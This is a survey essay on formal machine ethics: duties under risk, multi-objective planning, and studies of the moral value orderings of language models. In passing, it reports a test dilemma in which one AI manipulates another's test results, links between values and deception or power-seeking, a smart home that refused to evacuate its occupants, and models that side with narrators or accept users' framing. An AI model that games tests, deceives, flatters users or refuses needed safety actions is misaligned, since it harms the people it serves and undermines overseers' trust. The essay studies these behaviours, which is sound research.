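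A designer can set the distances by asking experts what chance of death would make a full cure exactly as good as certain relief. If they answer 1 in 10,000, death needs a code of about −10,000. However, the designer may then have to use the same number for trade-offs between people as well. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* gives the example of scoring an injury at −10 and a death at −100, which makes ten injuries as bad as one death.

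Fractional degrees also cause trouble for clauses of lower bounds, as a new calculation from the robot's two published tables shows. Let p be the probability that the patient has already refused, and 1 − p the probability that a reminder is due. Averaging the two tables gives reminding these differentials over warning:

- honouring commitments: 2 − 3p
- readiness: −1
- avoiding harm: −2p
- autonomy: 1

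The other three are 0. If p is 0, the principle favours reminding. If p is just 0.01, the differential on avoiding harm is −0.02, and every clause that could favour reminding requires at least 0 there. The principle can favour warning only if warning leads by at least one whole step on avoiding harm, which happens only when p reaches 0.5. When p is above 0 but below 0.5, the principle therefore favours neither action.

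With whole numbers, a bound of 0 has the same effect as a bound just above −1, so the training cases don't determine which of the two the ethicist would accept. If all the bounds were loosened in this way, reminding and warning would still tie when p is between 0 and 0.5, because reminding would beat warning whenever p is below 0.5 and warning would beat reminding whenever p is above 0. A principle learned from cases whose outcomes are certain therefore needs new verdicts on cases whose outcomes are uncertain.

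### Absolute duties under risk

Instead of deciding how much clear skin would outweigh a death, a designer may make protecting life a hard constraint or the highest duty in a strict priority order. The rule must then cover actions that only *might* violate the duty. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) examines three ways to do this and finds problems with each.

If any chance of a violation counts, a hard constraint excludes almost every action. For instance, anything a person does might break a promise they have forgotten, so an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid it. A strict priority among duties would still select an action, the one with the smallest chance of violating the highest duty, however small the difference. Two actions rarely have exactly the same chance, so the lower duties would hardly ever matter.

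If only a certain violation counts, the duty almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain.

The remaining option is a threshold, such as a 5% chance of a violation. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, illustrate a problem with this using a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. Suppose killing him is absolutely wrong if he is causing the avalanche by accident and permissible if he is doing it on purpose. If there is a 4% chance that it is an accident, the threshold allows the shot. Now suppose there are two such skiers, each threatening a different group, and the chances are independent. Each shot is permissible whether or not the other takes place. But the chance of killing at least one innocent person by shooting both is 1 − 0.96² ≈ 7.8%, which is over the threshold.

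Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that constraints protect individual people, not sums of people. The presence of a second skier doesn't make either one more likely to be innocent. Nobody's risk exceeds 5%, so they conclude that both shots are permissible.

Huemer objects that a limit on the risk to each individual can favour a massacre. Suppose the limit is 10% and a soldier has two ways to end a war, each of which would save far more lives than it took. He could shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he could have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a 10% risk, so the limit allows the soldier to destroy a city but not to shoot the man. A defender could also limit the expected number of victims, but that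 would mean adding up risks across people, which the reply was meant to avoid.

Another reply applies the threshold to a whole series of actions. Huemer tests this on criminal trials, where an absolutist might forbid punishing the innocent. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the 5% threshold, or 1 in 20,000. After just over 1,000 convictions, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person would reach 5%, and a million convictions would include about 50 innocent people. If each juror counted only the risks from their own earlier trials, members of the same jury would need different standards of proof.

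Huemer's solution is to give every duty a finite weight. If a violation that is sure to happen counts W against an action, a violation with probability p counts p × W. This needs the same measured quantities as the drug example. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that strict priorities need not be abandoned and that theories containing them can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations.

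These problems matter in practice for a machine that acts often. If a robot is allowed to take actions that each carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and it takes 100 of them a day, it has about a 97% chance of causing serious harm within a year. Its designer could limit the total risk for the year, but the robot might reach that limit by October and stop helping. Comparing whole plans in advance makes more sense, since the designer chooses the actions in a plan together.

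### Duties as rewards over a sequence of actions

The standard model for such plans is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each transition. A *policy* specifies what to do in each state, and its value is the expected total reward from following it. To represent several duties, a designer replaces the single reward with a vector that has one entry per duty. Each policy then has an expected total for each duty.

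These vectors need a combination rule, just as action vectors do. Suppose a robot has to fetch medicine while the patient is asleep. The table gives each of three policies two invented values, one for completing the task quickly and one for not disturbing him.

| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Total with ethical weight 0.5 | Weight 2 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry through the bedroom | 10 | −3 | 8.5 | 4 | −2 |
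| Go through the bedroom slowly | 8 | −1 | 7.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Go round | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the ethical value has strict priority, the best policy is to go round. If any ethical value of at least −1 is acceptable, the best policy is to go through slowly, since that is the fastest policy that meets this threshold. With a weighted sum, any of the three policies can be best, depending on the weight.

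*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* describes systems of each type. Mihail Stojanovski and colleagues rank avoiding harm strictly above doing good. Justin Svegliato and colleagues maximise the task reward subject to a moral principle, though there may be no policy that satisfies it. Manel Rodriguez-Soto, Maite Lopez-Sanchez and Juan Rodriguez-Aguilar add weighted penalties for breaking norms and weighted rewards for praiseworthy actions to an agent's existing rewards, and adjust the weights so that the agent learns to behave ethically.

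### Ethical embedding

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call this approach *ethical embedding*. Most learning programs accept only a single reward, so the aim is to find a weight at which the policy with the highest total is also the ethical one. The ethical policy here is the one with the best task value among those with the highest possible ethical value. In the example, that means going round. It beats another policy whenever

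weight > (other policy's task value − ethical policy's task value) / (ethical policy's ethical value − other policy's ethical value).

For hurrying, this is (10 − 5) / (0 − (−3)) = 1.67, and for going slowly it is (8 − 5) / (0 − (−1)) = 3. The weight must exceed both, so any weight above 3 works. A program doesn't have to check every policy, because many would not have the highest total at any weight.

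The weight is valid only for the environment in which the designer computed it. If a shorter route through the bedroom raised the task value of going slowly from 8 to 14, the weight would have to exceed 9. Otherwise the robot would go back to disturbing the patient, even though nobody had changed its ethical rewards.

Embedding has the same difficulty as absolute duties. Suppose a robot that goes through slowly has a 1% chance of waking the patient. Going through slowly then has an ethical value of −0.01, and the required weight rises to 3 / 0.01 = 300. At that weight, the robot always goes round to avoid a risk that most patients would accept. The method guarantees that the agent will follow the ethical rewards, so the designer should be confident that those rewards treat small risks correctly.

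### Planning with several moral theories

A reward vector still consists of numbers, and each number is an expected total. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) drops both restrictions with its notion of a *moral consideration*, which has five parts:

- a type of *worth*, which may be a number, a true-or-false value or something more complex;
- a judgement function, which gives the worth of a step from one state to another;
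- an aggregation function, which combines the worth of the possible next steps, their probabilities and the worth of what may follow into one estimate;
- a preference relation, which ranks these estimates;
- a consistency test, which tells the planner when two successive estimates are close enough to stop refining them.

The paper's example is an old dilemma in which Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and may die without it. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to take it. In a simple version, Hal's next delivery is two hours away, and he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both survive, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. Each death counts as −10.

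For a utilitarian consideration, the aggregation function computes an average weighted by probability. Stealing has an expected worth of 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5. Waiting has an expected worth of −8.4 because it carries an 84% chance of Hal's death. An absolute rule against theft uses true and false instead of numbers, and its aggregation function returns "violated" if any possible outcome involves theft. The designer therefore chooses how to treat risk for each consideration separately.

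Thresholds are harder to handle. The planner discards inferior plans as it goes, which is safe only if the better of two continuations stays better whatever steps came before. Suppose a consideration treats all risks below 5% as equal. The planner might then keep a continuation with a 4% risk and discard one with a 1% risk. If an earlier step already carried a 3% risk, the total would be about 7%, which is over the threshold, instead of about 4%. A designer can avoid this by storing the actual risk and applying the threshold only to complete plans.

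Each moral theory in the system uses one or more considerations, and the people who approve the system rank the theories. Two theories can share a rank if those people are undecided between them. To choose a policy, the planner uses *hypothetical retrospection*, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that judges a decision by imagining how it would look after each possible outcome. An outcome counts against a policy if, according to some theory,

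1. another policy could have led to a better outcome, and
2. that other policy also had better prospects when the agent made the choice.

For example, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. It has cause for regret if it makes the beauty product, but not if it chooses research and fails, because research had the better prospects. A policy's *non-acceptability* is the probability of such regret, added up over the theories, and the planner picks the policy that scores lowest. The planner ignores an objection to a policy under one theory if the policy is better than the alternative under a higher-ranked theory.

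The experiments use a longer version of Hal's story, divided into 20 ten-minute steps. At each step without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying. He may be caught on the way to Carla's house, and Carla has a 10% chance of dying at each step once her insulin is gone. One theory counts only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's.

| Theories | Chosen policy | Hal's expected worth | Carla's expected worth | Non-acceptability |
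|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's, equal rank | Steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.109 |
| Carla's ranked first | Wait | −10.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Hal's ranked first | Steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Equal rank, plus a ban on theft | Steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.237 |
| Hal's ranked above Carla's, plus a ban on theft without compensation | Steal and leave a large sum | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.147 |

Ranking Carla's theory first makes Hal wait at home, because no risk to her is acceptable. Ranking Hal's theory first makes any chance of saving him worth the danger to her. Both results illustrate the view that any chance of a violation counts.

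The paper's own rules indicate that stealing scores 0.109 under equal ranks because of an objection under Carla's theory, although the paper suggests the reason is that Hal may steal the insulin and die anyway. Hal's theory gives no grounds for objecting to stealing, since no other policy offers him better prospects, and the score falls to 0 when his theory outranks Carla's.

The ban on theft adds 0.128, which matches the chance that Hal survives two steps without being caught (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8). A large payment has a 70% chance of covering the cost of the insulin, so 30% of that 0.128 should remain, for a total of 0.109 + 0.038 = 0.147. This is the published figure, but the total includes Carla's objection, which the ranking listed for that run should have blocked, so the run may have used equal ranks.

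The method counts how often someone would have cause for regret, but not how much better the alternative was. Stealing improves Hal's prospects by 1.28 and worsens Carla's by 1.10, so the two policies are close. But by the same rules, waiting would score almost 1, against 0.109 for stealing, because Hal almost certainly dies if he waits and would have had better prospects by stealing. Waiting would score the same even if stealing had offered him only a 1% chance of survival.

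The planner can also handle non-moral goals. An ethical investment system might donate its owner's money until the business went bankrupt, so the designer sets a budget and the planner discards any policy whose expected cost exceeds it. Computing time is a tighter limit. The planner solved each version of Hal's story in less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, but the story has only 286 combinations of state and time. The planner compares every possible history of every remaining policy, and the number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. The paper recommends the current algorithm for small problems that need more ethical scrutiny.

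## Language models as encoders of dilemmas and as holders of an ordering

The insulin planner and the eldercare robot work on situations that people have already broken down into features and numbers, but most dilemmas reach an adviser as prose, such as a message typed into a chat window. Language models can read that prose, so researchers have used them to produce the representation. The models will also choose between actions when asked, and researchers have tried to work out what preference ordering those choices follow and whether they can teach a model a different one.

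### From prose to values, rights and duties

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to list the values, rights and duties that bear on 31,000 short situations written by people. It produced 218,000 items and labeled each one as supporting the action, opposing it, or possibly doing either. Three crowdworkers checked each item in a tenth of the data. All three approved 91% of these items and 87% of the labels.

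The team then trained a smaller model, Kaleido, on this dataset. Given a new situation, Kaleido generates 100 candidate items and discards those with low relevance and those that nearly repeat another. It gives each remaining item a relevance score and a valence, which says how far the item supports or opposes the action. A simple extension turns these into a verdict:

score of the action = Σ (relevance of item × valence of item).

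This is a weighted sum whose features are chosen separately for each situation. A user can read each item's contribution and set it to zero. An item's valence can also change with context, as Dancy's holism requires. For "Leticia kisses Marco", consent could count for or against the kiss, but it counts against it once the description adds that Marco doesn't agree.

However, the relevance scores are a poor substitute for moral weights, because Kaleido learned to predict whether GPT-4 would list an item for a situation, not how much the item matters. Even as a measure of relevance, the scores correlate only weakly (0.25 to 0.31) with the share of people who consider an item relevant.

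The sum can also count one concern several times. For "driving at the maximum speed of the road", Sorensen and colleagues list eight items, six of which oppose the action. Three are about safety (safety, the right to safety, and the right to life and physical integrity) and three are about obeying rules (rule-following, law-abiding behaviour and the duty to follow traffic laws). Kaleido's repetition filter compares wording and meaning, but all six items passed it. The objections about rules are also doubtful, since the phrase could easily mean driving at the legal limit.

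Kaleido's scores gave the right answer 48% to 78% of the time on four collections of everyday moral judgements that it was not trained on. Always giving the most common answer would have been right 47% to 63% of the time. A model trained on those judgements was right 78% to 87% of the time, but its answers don't come with a list of items to inspect.

Later datasets attach values to a choice between two actions, which is closer to the cases in GenEth. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) contains 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two actions, the people affected and the values behind each action. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) simplifies further. Its prompt describes the situation and the benefits and drawbacks of both options, and the model has to name the single dominant value behind each in one to four words. These labels are easy to count, but they would be too coarse for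 the driver speeding to hospital, because leaving him in control both respects his autonomy and prevents harm, and a single label would leave out one of these.

### Duties as logical constraints

Listing values doesn't show that they conflict, because another action might satisfy them all. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) check for this with Z3, a solver that determines whether logical statements can all be true together.

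They had Gemma-4 31B, an open-weight language model from Google, extract dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. For each dilemma, the model wrote a premise P describing the situation and two duties, D₁ and D₂, all as statements about true-or-false variables. A dilemma passes if Z3 confirms that

1. P and D₁ can be true together,
2. P and D₂ can be true together, and
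3. P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all be true together.

Each duty can then be fulfilled on its own, but no course of action fulfils both. Of 185 extracted dilemmas, 156 passed. A model invented a separate batch of 130, of which 101 passed. Of the 29 that failed, 20 had compatible duties and nine had faulty encodings, usually because the premise already ruled out one of the duties.

The example in the team's own extraction prompt, in which a man steals bread for a starving child, has this last fault. The premise states that the child is starving, that the man has no legal means of getting food, and that the bread is stolen. The first duty is "if the child is starving, the bread is stolen", and the second is "the bread is not stolen". The second duty contradicts the premise, so the example fails the second test. Deleting "the bread is stolen" from the premise fixes the contradiction.

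But the repaired version would still pass Z3's check if the premise said that the man *does* have legal means of getting food, because the first duty as written requires theft whenever the child is starving. There would be no dilemma in that case, since he could buy a loaf and feed the child without breaking the law. Someone still has to check the formulas against the story, because an encoding can look reasonable and be wrong, as with the smart home that refused to evacuate its occupants.

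The encoding also treats both duties as hard constraints, so it can establish that they conflict but not express that one outweighs the other. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest weighted constraints, with weights that someone would have to supply. The solver would then search for the course of action whose violated constraints have the lowest total weight.

### Consistent verdicts that are no better

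The verified dilemmas were training material for an experiment on moral argument. The team paired each one with five ethical frameworks, including Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and care ethics, which gave 780 prompts. A smaller model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight answers to each prompt. The same model then compared every pair of answers, in both orders, on the quality of their arguments, and training rewarded the answers that won.

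The team tested the trained model on moral questions from outside the training data. For comparison, they prompted the untrained model with four carefully chosen examples.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
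| Accepts the user's framing of a personal problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not reported |

Training more than halved how often the model changed its verdict and made its answers much more direct, but its judgement did not improve. It agreed with the narrator about as often as before, accepted the user's framing more often, and did slightly worse on the fables. The framing figures depend heavily on the scorer, but the share of answers accepting the user's framing also rose when the larger Gemma-4 31B scored them, from 54.3% before training to 58.6% afterwards.

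"Consistency" in the paper's title means giving the same verdict when the options are reordered. This is unrelated to Z3, so the experiment is not evidence against logical checks. However, both kinds of check can pass a program that gives bad verdicts. A program that always chose the action that breaks a promise would be consistent under reordering, and its rule would contain no logical contradiction. Anderson and Anderson's consistency test for GenEth's principles has the same limit. Anyone relying on these checks needs separate evidence that the verdicts are good.

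The team trained only the 4B model, once in each of three configurations. Each run made the model more consistent but no less likely to side with the narrator. The effect on larger models is unknown.

### Turning choices into ratings of values

A language model that gives verdicts may be following some ordering of values, even if nobody wrote one down. Researchers try to recover it with Elo ratings, a system devised for ranking chess players. Each choice between two actions counts as a match between the values behind them. In a common version, every value starts at 1,000 and each match changes the ratings as follows:

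expected score of i = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of j − rating of i) / 400))

new rating of i = old rating of i + 32 × (result − expected score of i)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If truthfulness and care both start at 1,000 and the model picks the truthful action, truthfulness rises to 1,016 and care falls to 984. Once a value is 100 points ahead, its expected score is 0.64, so another win adds 11.5 points and a loss subtracts 20.5. The formula for the expected score is the Bradley-Terry curve on a different scale.

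In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 3,000 dilemmas that an AI system might face. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has been manipulating its test results, but exposing the manipulation would halt promising trials for terminally ill patients. Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and assigned the values behind each action to 16 classes, which the team drew from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Human annotators checked 150 of the dilemmas and gave a rating of 4.25 out of 5 for how well the values supported the actions.

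The team tested more than 20 models. The leading models all ranked privacy first or second, and ranked creativity, adaptability and learning near the bottom. They differed on care. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked it in their top three, but GPT-4.1 ranked it 10th and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked it 11th.

Asking models about their values gave quite different rankings from those based on their choices. When asked questions such as "Which is more important to uphold?", GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both placed privacy 14th of the 16 values, although both ranked it first in their choices. The two kinds of ranking were slightly negatively correlated for each model (−0.12 and −0.32), so a designer can't learn a model's ordering by asking for it.

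Chiu and colleagues hope the ratings can give early warning of risky behaviour. In their dilemmas, actions associated with truthfulness were 78% less likely to involve seeking power, and actions associated with care were 69% more likely to involve deception. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned both the values and the risk labels to the same actions. An action the model labels truthful is unlikely to also be labelled deceptive.

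A second test avoids this problem. The team compared the ratings of 28 models with their published scores on HarmBench, which measures whether a model assists with harmful requests. Models that rated privacy higher tended to be safer (correlation 0.51), and models that rated care higher tended to be less safe (−0.48). Six of the 16 values had a statistically significant correlation with the scores, compared with about one expected by chance. However, many of the models come from the same families, so they are not 28 independent cases.

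An Elo rating doesn't record how much of each value is at stake in a choice. A model might protect privacy when doing so causes only minor inconvenience, but give it up to save a life. Privacy could still get the top rating if the dataset contains more dilemmas of the first kind, so a top rating doesn't establish that the model gives a value strict priority. The method also produces a ranking even when the choices have no consistent order. If a model favors the first of three values over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, all three end up with similar ratings, as if the model were indifferent between them.

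The newest models in this study were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all available by May 2025. Their rankings may not hold for models from late 2026.

### Do the ratings add up?

If a model's ordering comes from a weighted sum, its ratings of single acts should predict how it judges combinations of them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, tested this on judgements of people. They first asked a model which of two people is morally better, describing each by one act, and used its choices to rate 229 acts. They then combined acts into 160 two-act profiles and asked the model to compare people described by these profiles.

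They ran ten models in May 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4, and collected 29,134 choices. On average, the sum of a profile's two act ratings explained 73% of the variance in the profile's own rating. The figure ranged from 56% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 80% for Qwen3.5-Flash.

The remaining variance was not all noise. The team had also graded each act from −2 for an extreme wrong to +2 for an extreme virtue, and compared two kinds of profile:

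- an extreme virtue with a minor wrong (+2, −1), such as pulling a stranger and a baby from a burning car, and having drinks with a colleague during work hours without the boss knowing;
- two minor virtues (+1, +1), such as giving a homeless person a spare sandwich, and reminding a waiter about an unpaid bill.

The act ratings in the two groups had almost the same average sum, 2,119 and 2,120, but all ten models rated the first group higher, by an average of 35 Elo points. With that gap, the first kind of profile should beat the second about 55% of the time, so the effect, though reliable, is modest. It remained when the team replaced their grades with those of human annotators, and when they compared only profiles with closely matched sums.

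The models also agreed with each other more than people did. In each of five such comparisons, all ten models favoured the same profile, whereas 25 human participants chose that profile only 62% of the time, which is not clearly different from an even split. When one profile was much stronger than the other, people agreed with the models 91% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models do not simply add the values of individual acts. Kagan questioned the same additivity, and whether it holds again depends on the codes. Suppose the four grades, from extreme wrong to extreme virtue, are coded as −4, −1, 1 and 4. Single acts keep the same order, but an extreme virtue with a minor wrong now totals 3, more than the 2 for two minor virtues. These invented codes also reproduce another of the team's results, that two minor wrongs (−2) outrank an extreme wrong with a minor virtue (−3).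 The experiment therefore shows that *Elo points* do not add up, but another way of scoring the acts still might. The team's check for nonlinearity doesn't rule this out, because it transforms the sum of the two ratings, not the individual ratings.

The experiment also can't distinguish adding from averaging. With two acts in every profile, the average is always half the sum, so both rules give the same ranking. Profiles of different lengths would separate them, because adding a minor virtue to an extreme one raises the total but lowers the average.

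The team later tested an older, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found a similar premium of 38 points. They did not test any models released after the ten from May.

### One ordering or several

Elo and Bradley-Terry assume that a language model has one ordering and departs from it at random. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that assumption on seven open-weight models. In one of the four tasks, the models chose which of two characters from the Moral Machine should be sacrificed. In the others, they chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two cities, and the longer-lived of two isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt.

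Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it has a single ordering with the same kind of random noise on every item, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The team measured how far each model fell below this minimum and compared the shortfall with what a single noisy ordering would produce. Nearly every model fell short by more than noise could explain. With the wording and the order of the options held fixed, every model did so on every task.

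GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

A cycle like this can arise from several orderings that are each free of cycles. Suppose a model follows one of three rankings at random each time it answers: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The pooled answers will form a cycle, as people's votes can, even though every answer came from a transitive ranking.

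Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture of up to five orderings, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores:

P(i over j) = Σ (share of ordering k) × [α/2 + (1 − α) × P(i over j according to ordering k)],

where α is the chance that the model picks at random, which can differ between orderings. They then computed an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering accounts for everything and rises as the shares become more equal. These are the results for the Moral Machine task:

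| Source of the choices | Effective number of orderings |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 |
| People | 2.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 |

The fitting procedure had trouble with Qwen 2.5 14B. It also became unreliable on artificial data with five orderings, so the figure for DeepSeek-R1 is best read as "many".

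The mixture usually predicted choices on pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-life tasks. But it doesn't explain every inconsistency. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ordering in the mixture, yet it had failed the test for a single noisy ordering. Something else must be causing its violations, perhaps noise that affects related comparisons together, which Chawla and colleagues acknowledge they can't distinguish from multiple orderings.

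The team suggests that several orderings on moral questions reflect several coherent systems of value. In the human data, the largest component (59%) protects children and pregnant women, and the second (26%) protects doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the first. The moral interpretation is less certain for the other models, because mixtures of orderings also appeared on questions of fact. For example, DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver third among US cities by population in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one, a difference that values don't explain. Some of the moral orderings could equally reflect confusion about particular characters, and the team has no independent evidence about what each one represents.

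Whatever the cause, if the model follows different orderings at different times, two patients with the same dilemma could receive opposite advice. An averaged ranking would hide this from the designer. The designer can check for it by asking the model the same questions many times and fitting a mixture, as the team did, instead of computing one set of ratings.

### Learning a value or what accompanies it

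A designer who doesn't like a model's ordering can try to teach it another by example, but the examples may not make clear which ordering they are meant to teach. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Deep Value Benchmark*, using six of Ross's duties (all but gratitude) and five values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition and security.

Each test begins with 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. The user might always pick an AI assistant that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. These choices fit a preference for avoiding harm and a preference for formality equally well. The final question swaps the styles, so that the formal assistant promotes justice and the informal one avoids harm. The model has to predict which one the user would pick, and the benchmark measures how often its prediction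 follows the value rather than the style.

Nine models from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 families followed the value in 30% of about 105,000 trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Every model scored below 50%, and the larger versions did slightly worse overall than the smaller ones. Providing 40 examples helped no more than providing five. The rate was highest for tradition (51%) and lowest for fidelity and self-improvement.

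These answers aren't clearly mistakes, because the examples are ambiguous. A user who cared about formal language would have made the same choices. The benchmark's stronger result is that the models did little better when the ambiguity was removed. An explicit instruction to generalise the underlying value raised the rate only to 33%. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because they kept mentioning the surface features in their reasoning.

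The models could identify the values well enough when Ashkinaze and colleagues named them. They seem to have more trouble inferring which value a series of choices has in common. An ethicist who teaches GenEth avoids much of this problem by declaring the features first, because the program can't learn from a description's tone if nobody has encoded it. Someone teaching a language model by example should instead vary tone, length and wording independently of the duties, and test the model on cases where following those cues would lead to a different choice than following the duties.

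The benchmark tests learning from examples in a prompt, without any change to the model. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, was the newest model tested, so the 30% figure applies to an earlier generation of models.

### Training one comparison at a time

In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) changed the models themselves. They used GPT-4o to generate 12,000 two-option dilemmas, 4,000 for each pair among honesty, justice and respect for autonomy, and translated them into four other languages. A second model checked the labels and wording and proposed changes to 4,055 dilemmas, about a third.

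Some problems remain even in the published example, in which a teenager has to decide whether to tell their parents that a younger sibling is lying about homework. The label is honesty against autonomy, but the teenager in the story is torn between honesty and fairness.

Without instructions, GPT-5-mini chose honesty over justice in 57% of the English dilemmas, justice over autonomy in 70%, and honesty over autonomy in 70%. Its majority choices therefore form a consistent ranking of honesty, then justice, then autonomy. When told which value to put first, it complied between 73% and 99% of the time in English but less reliably in Hindi. In Hindi, telling it to put honesty above justice slightly reduced how often it chose honesty, from 64.5% to 61.8%.

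The researchers then trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, on one comparison at a time. Before training, both mostly picked whichever option came first. Afterwards, they followed the intended comparison in more than 98% of the generated test dilemmas. With ordinary fine-tuning, they also followed it in more than 90% of a small set written by people.

This is strict priority between two values, because the training data reward the honest option whether the lie is trivial or serious.

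Agarwal and Choudhury also tried to reverse a comparison without further training on it. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the list of changes is called a task vector. When they subtracted this vector from the original model, the model produced nonsense, because the vector also contained what the model had learned about answering in the right format. They estimated that part by averaging the vectors of two models trained on opposite orderings of another pair, so that the opposed preferences would roughly cancel. They then removed it from the first vector and subtracted the remainder from the original model. With the 3B model, this method reached at least 96% of the accuracy of direct training in most cases, but only 85% for one pair in Hindi.

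The researchers combined the vectors for "honesty over justice" and "justice over autonomy", hoping for a model that puts honesty over autonomy, but the resulting model chose almost at random. The reversible vectors seem to encode separate comparisons rather than a shared ranking that would imply a third comparison. The three comparisons that the researchers trained by default were honesty over justice, justice over autonomy, and autonomy over honesty, which form a cycle. Each went into a separate model, so no model had to follow all three.

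One possible reason for the failure comes from *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which examined the internal activity of small models that had not been trained to follow instructions. For each of six moral concerns, such as care or authority, Reblitz-Richardson found the direction in the model's internal activity that best separates sentences about that concern from neutral ones. He did the same for dilemmas between each pair of concerns. A dilemma's direction was closer to those of its own two concerns than to those of a mismatched pair, but most of it was specific to the conflict. If the Llama models also represent the conflict between honesty and justice as partly separate from honesty and justice themselves, training on that conflict might change little about how they handle conflicts between honesty and autonomy.

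That explanation is untested, and the failure could instead come from the method of adding vectors. A more direct test would train a single model on the first two comparisons and then give it dilemmas of the third kind. Repeating the experiments with larger models would also be useful, since all the models trained here had 1 or 3 billion parameters.
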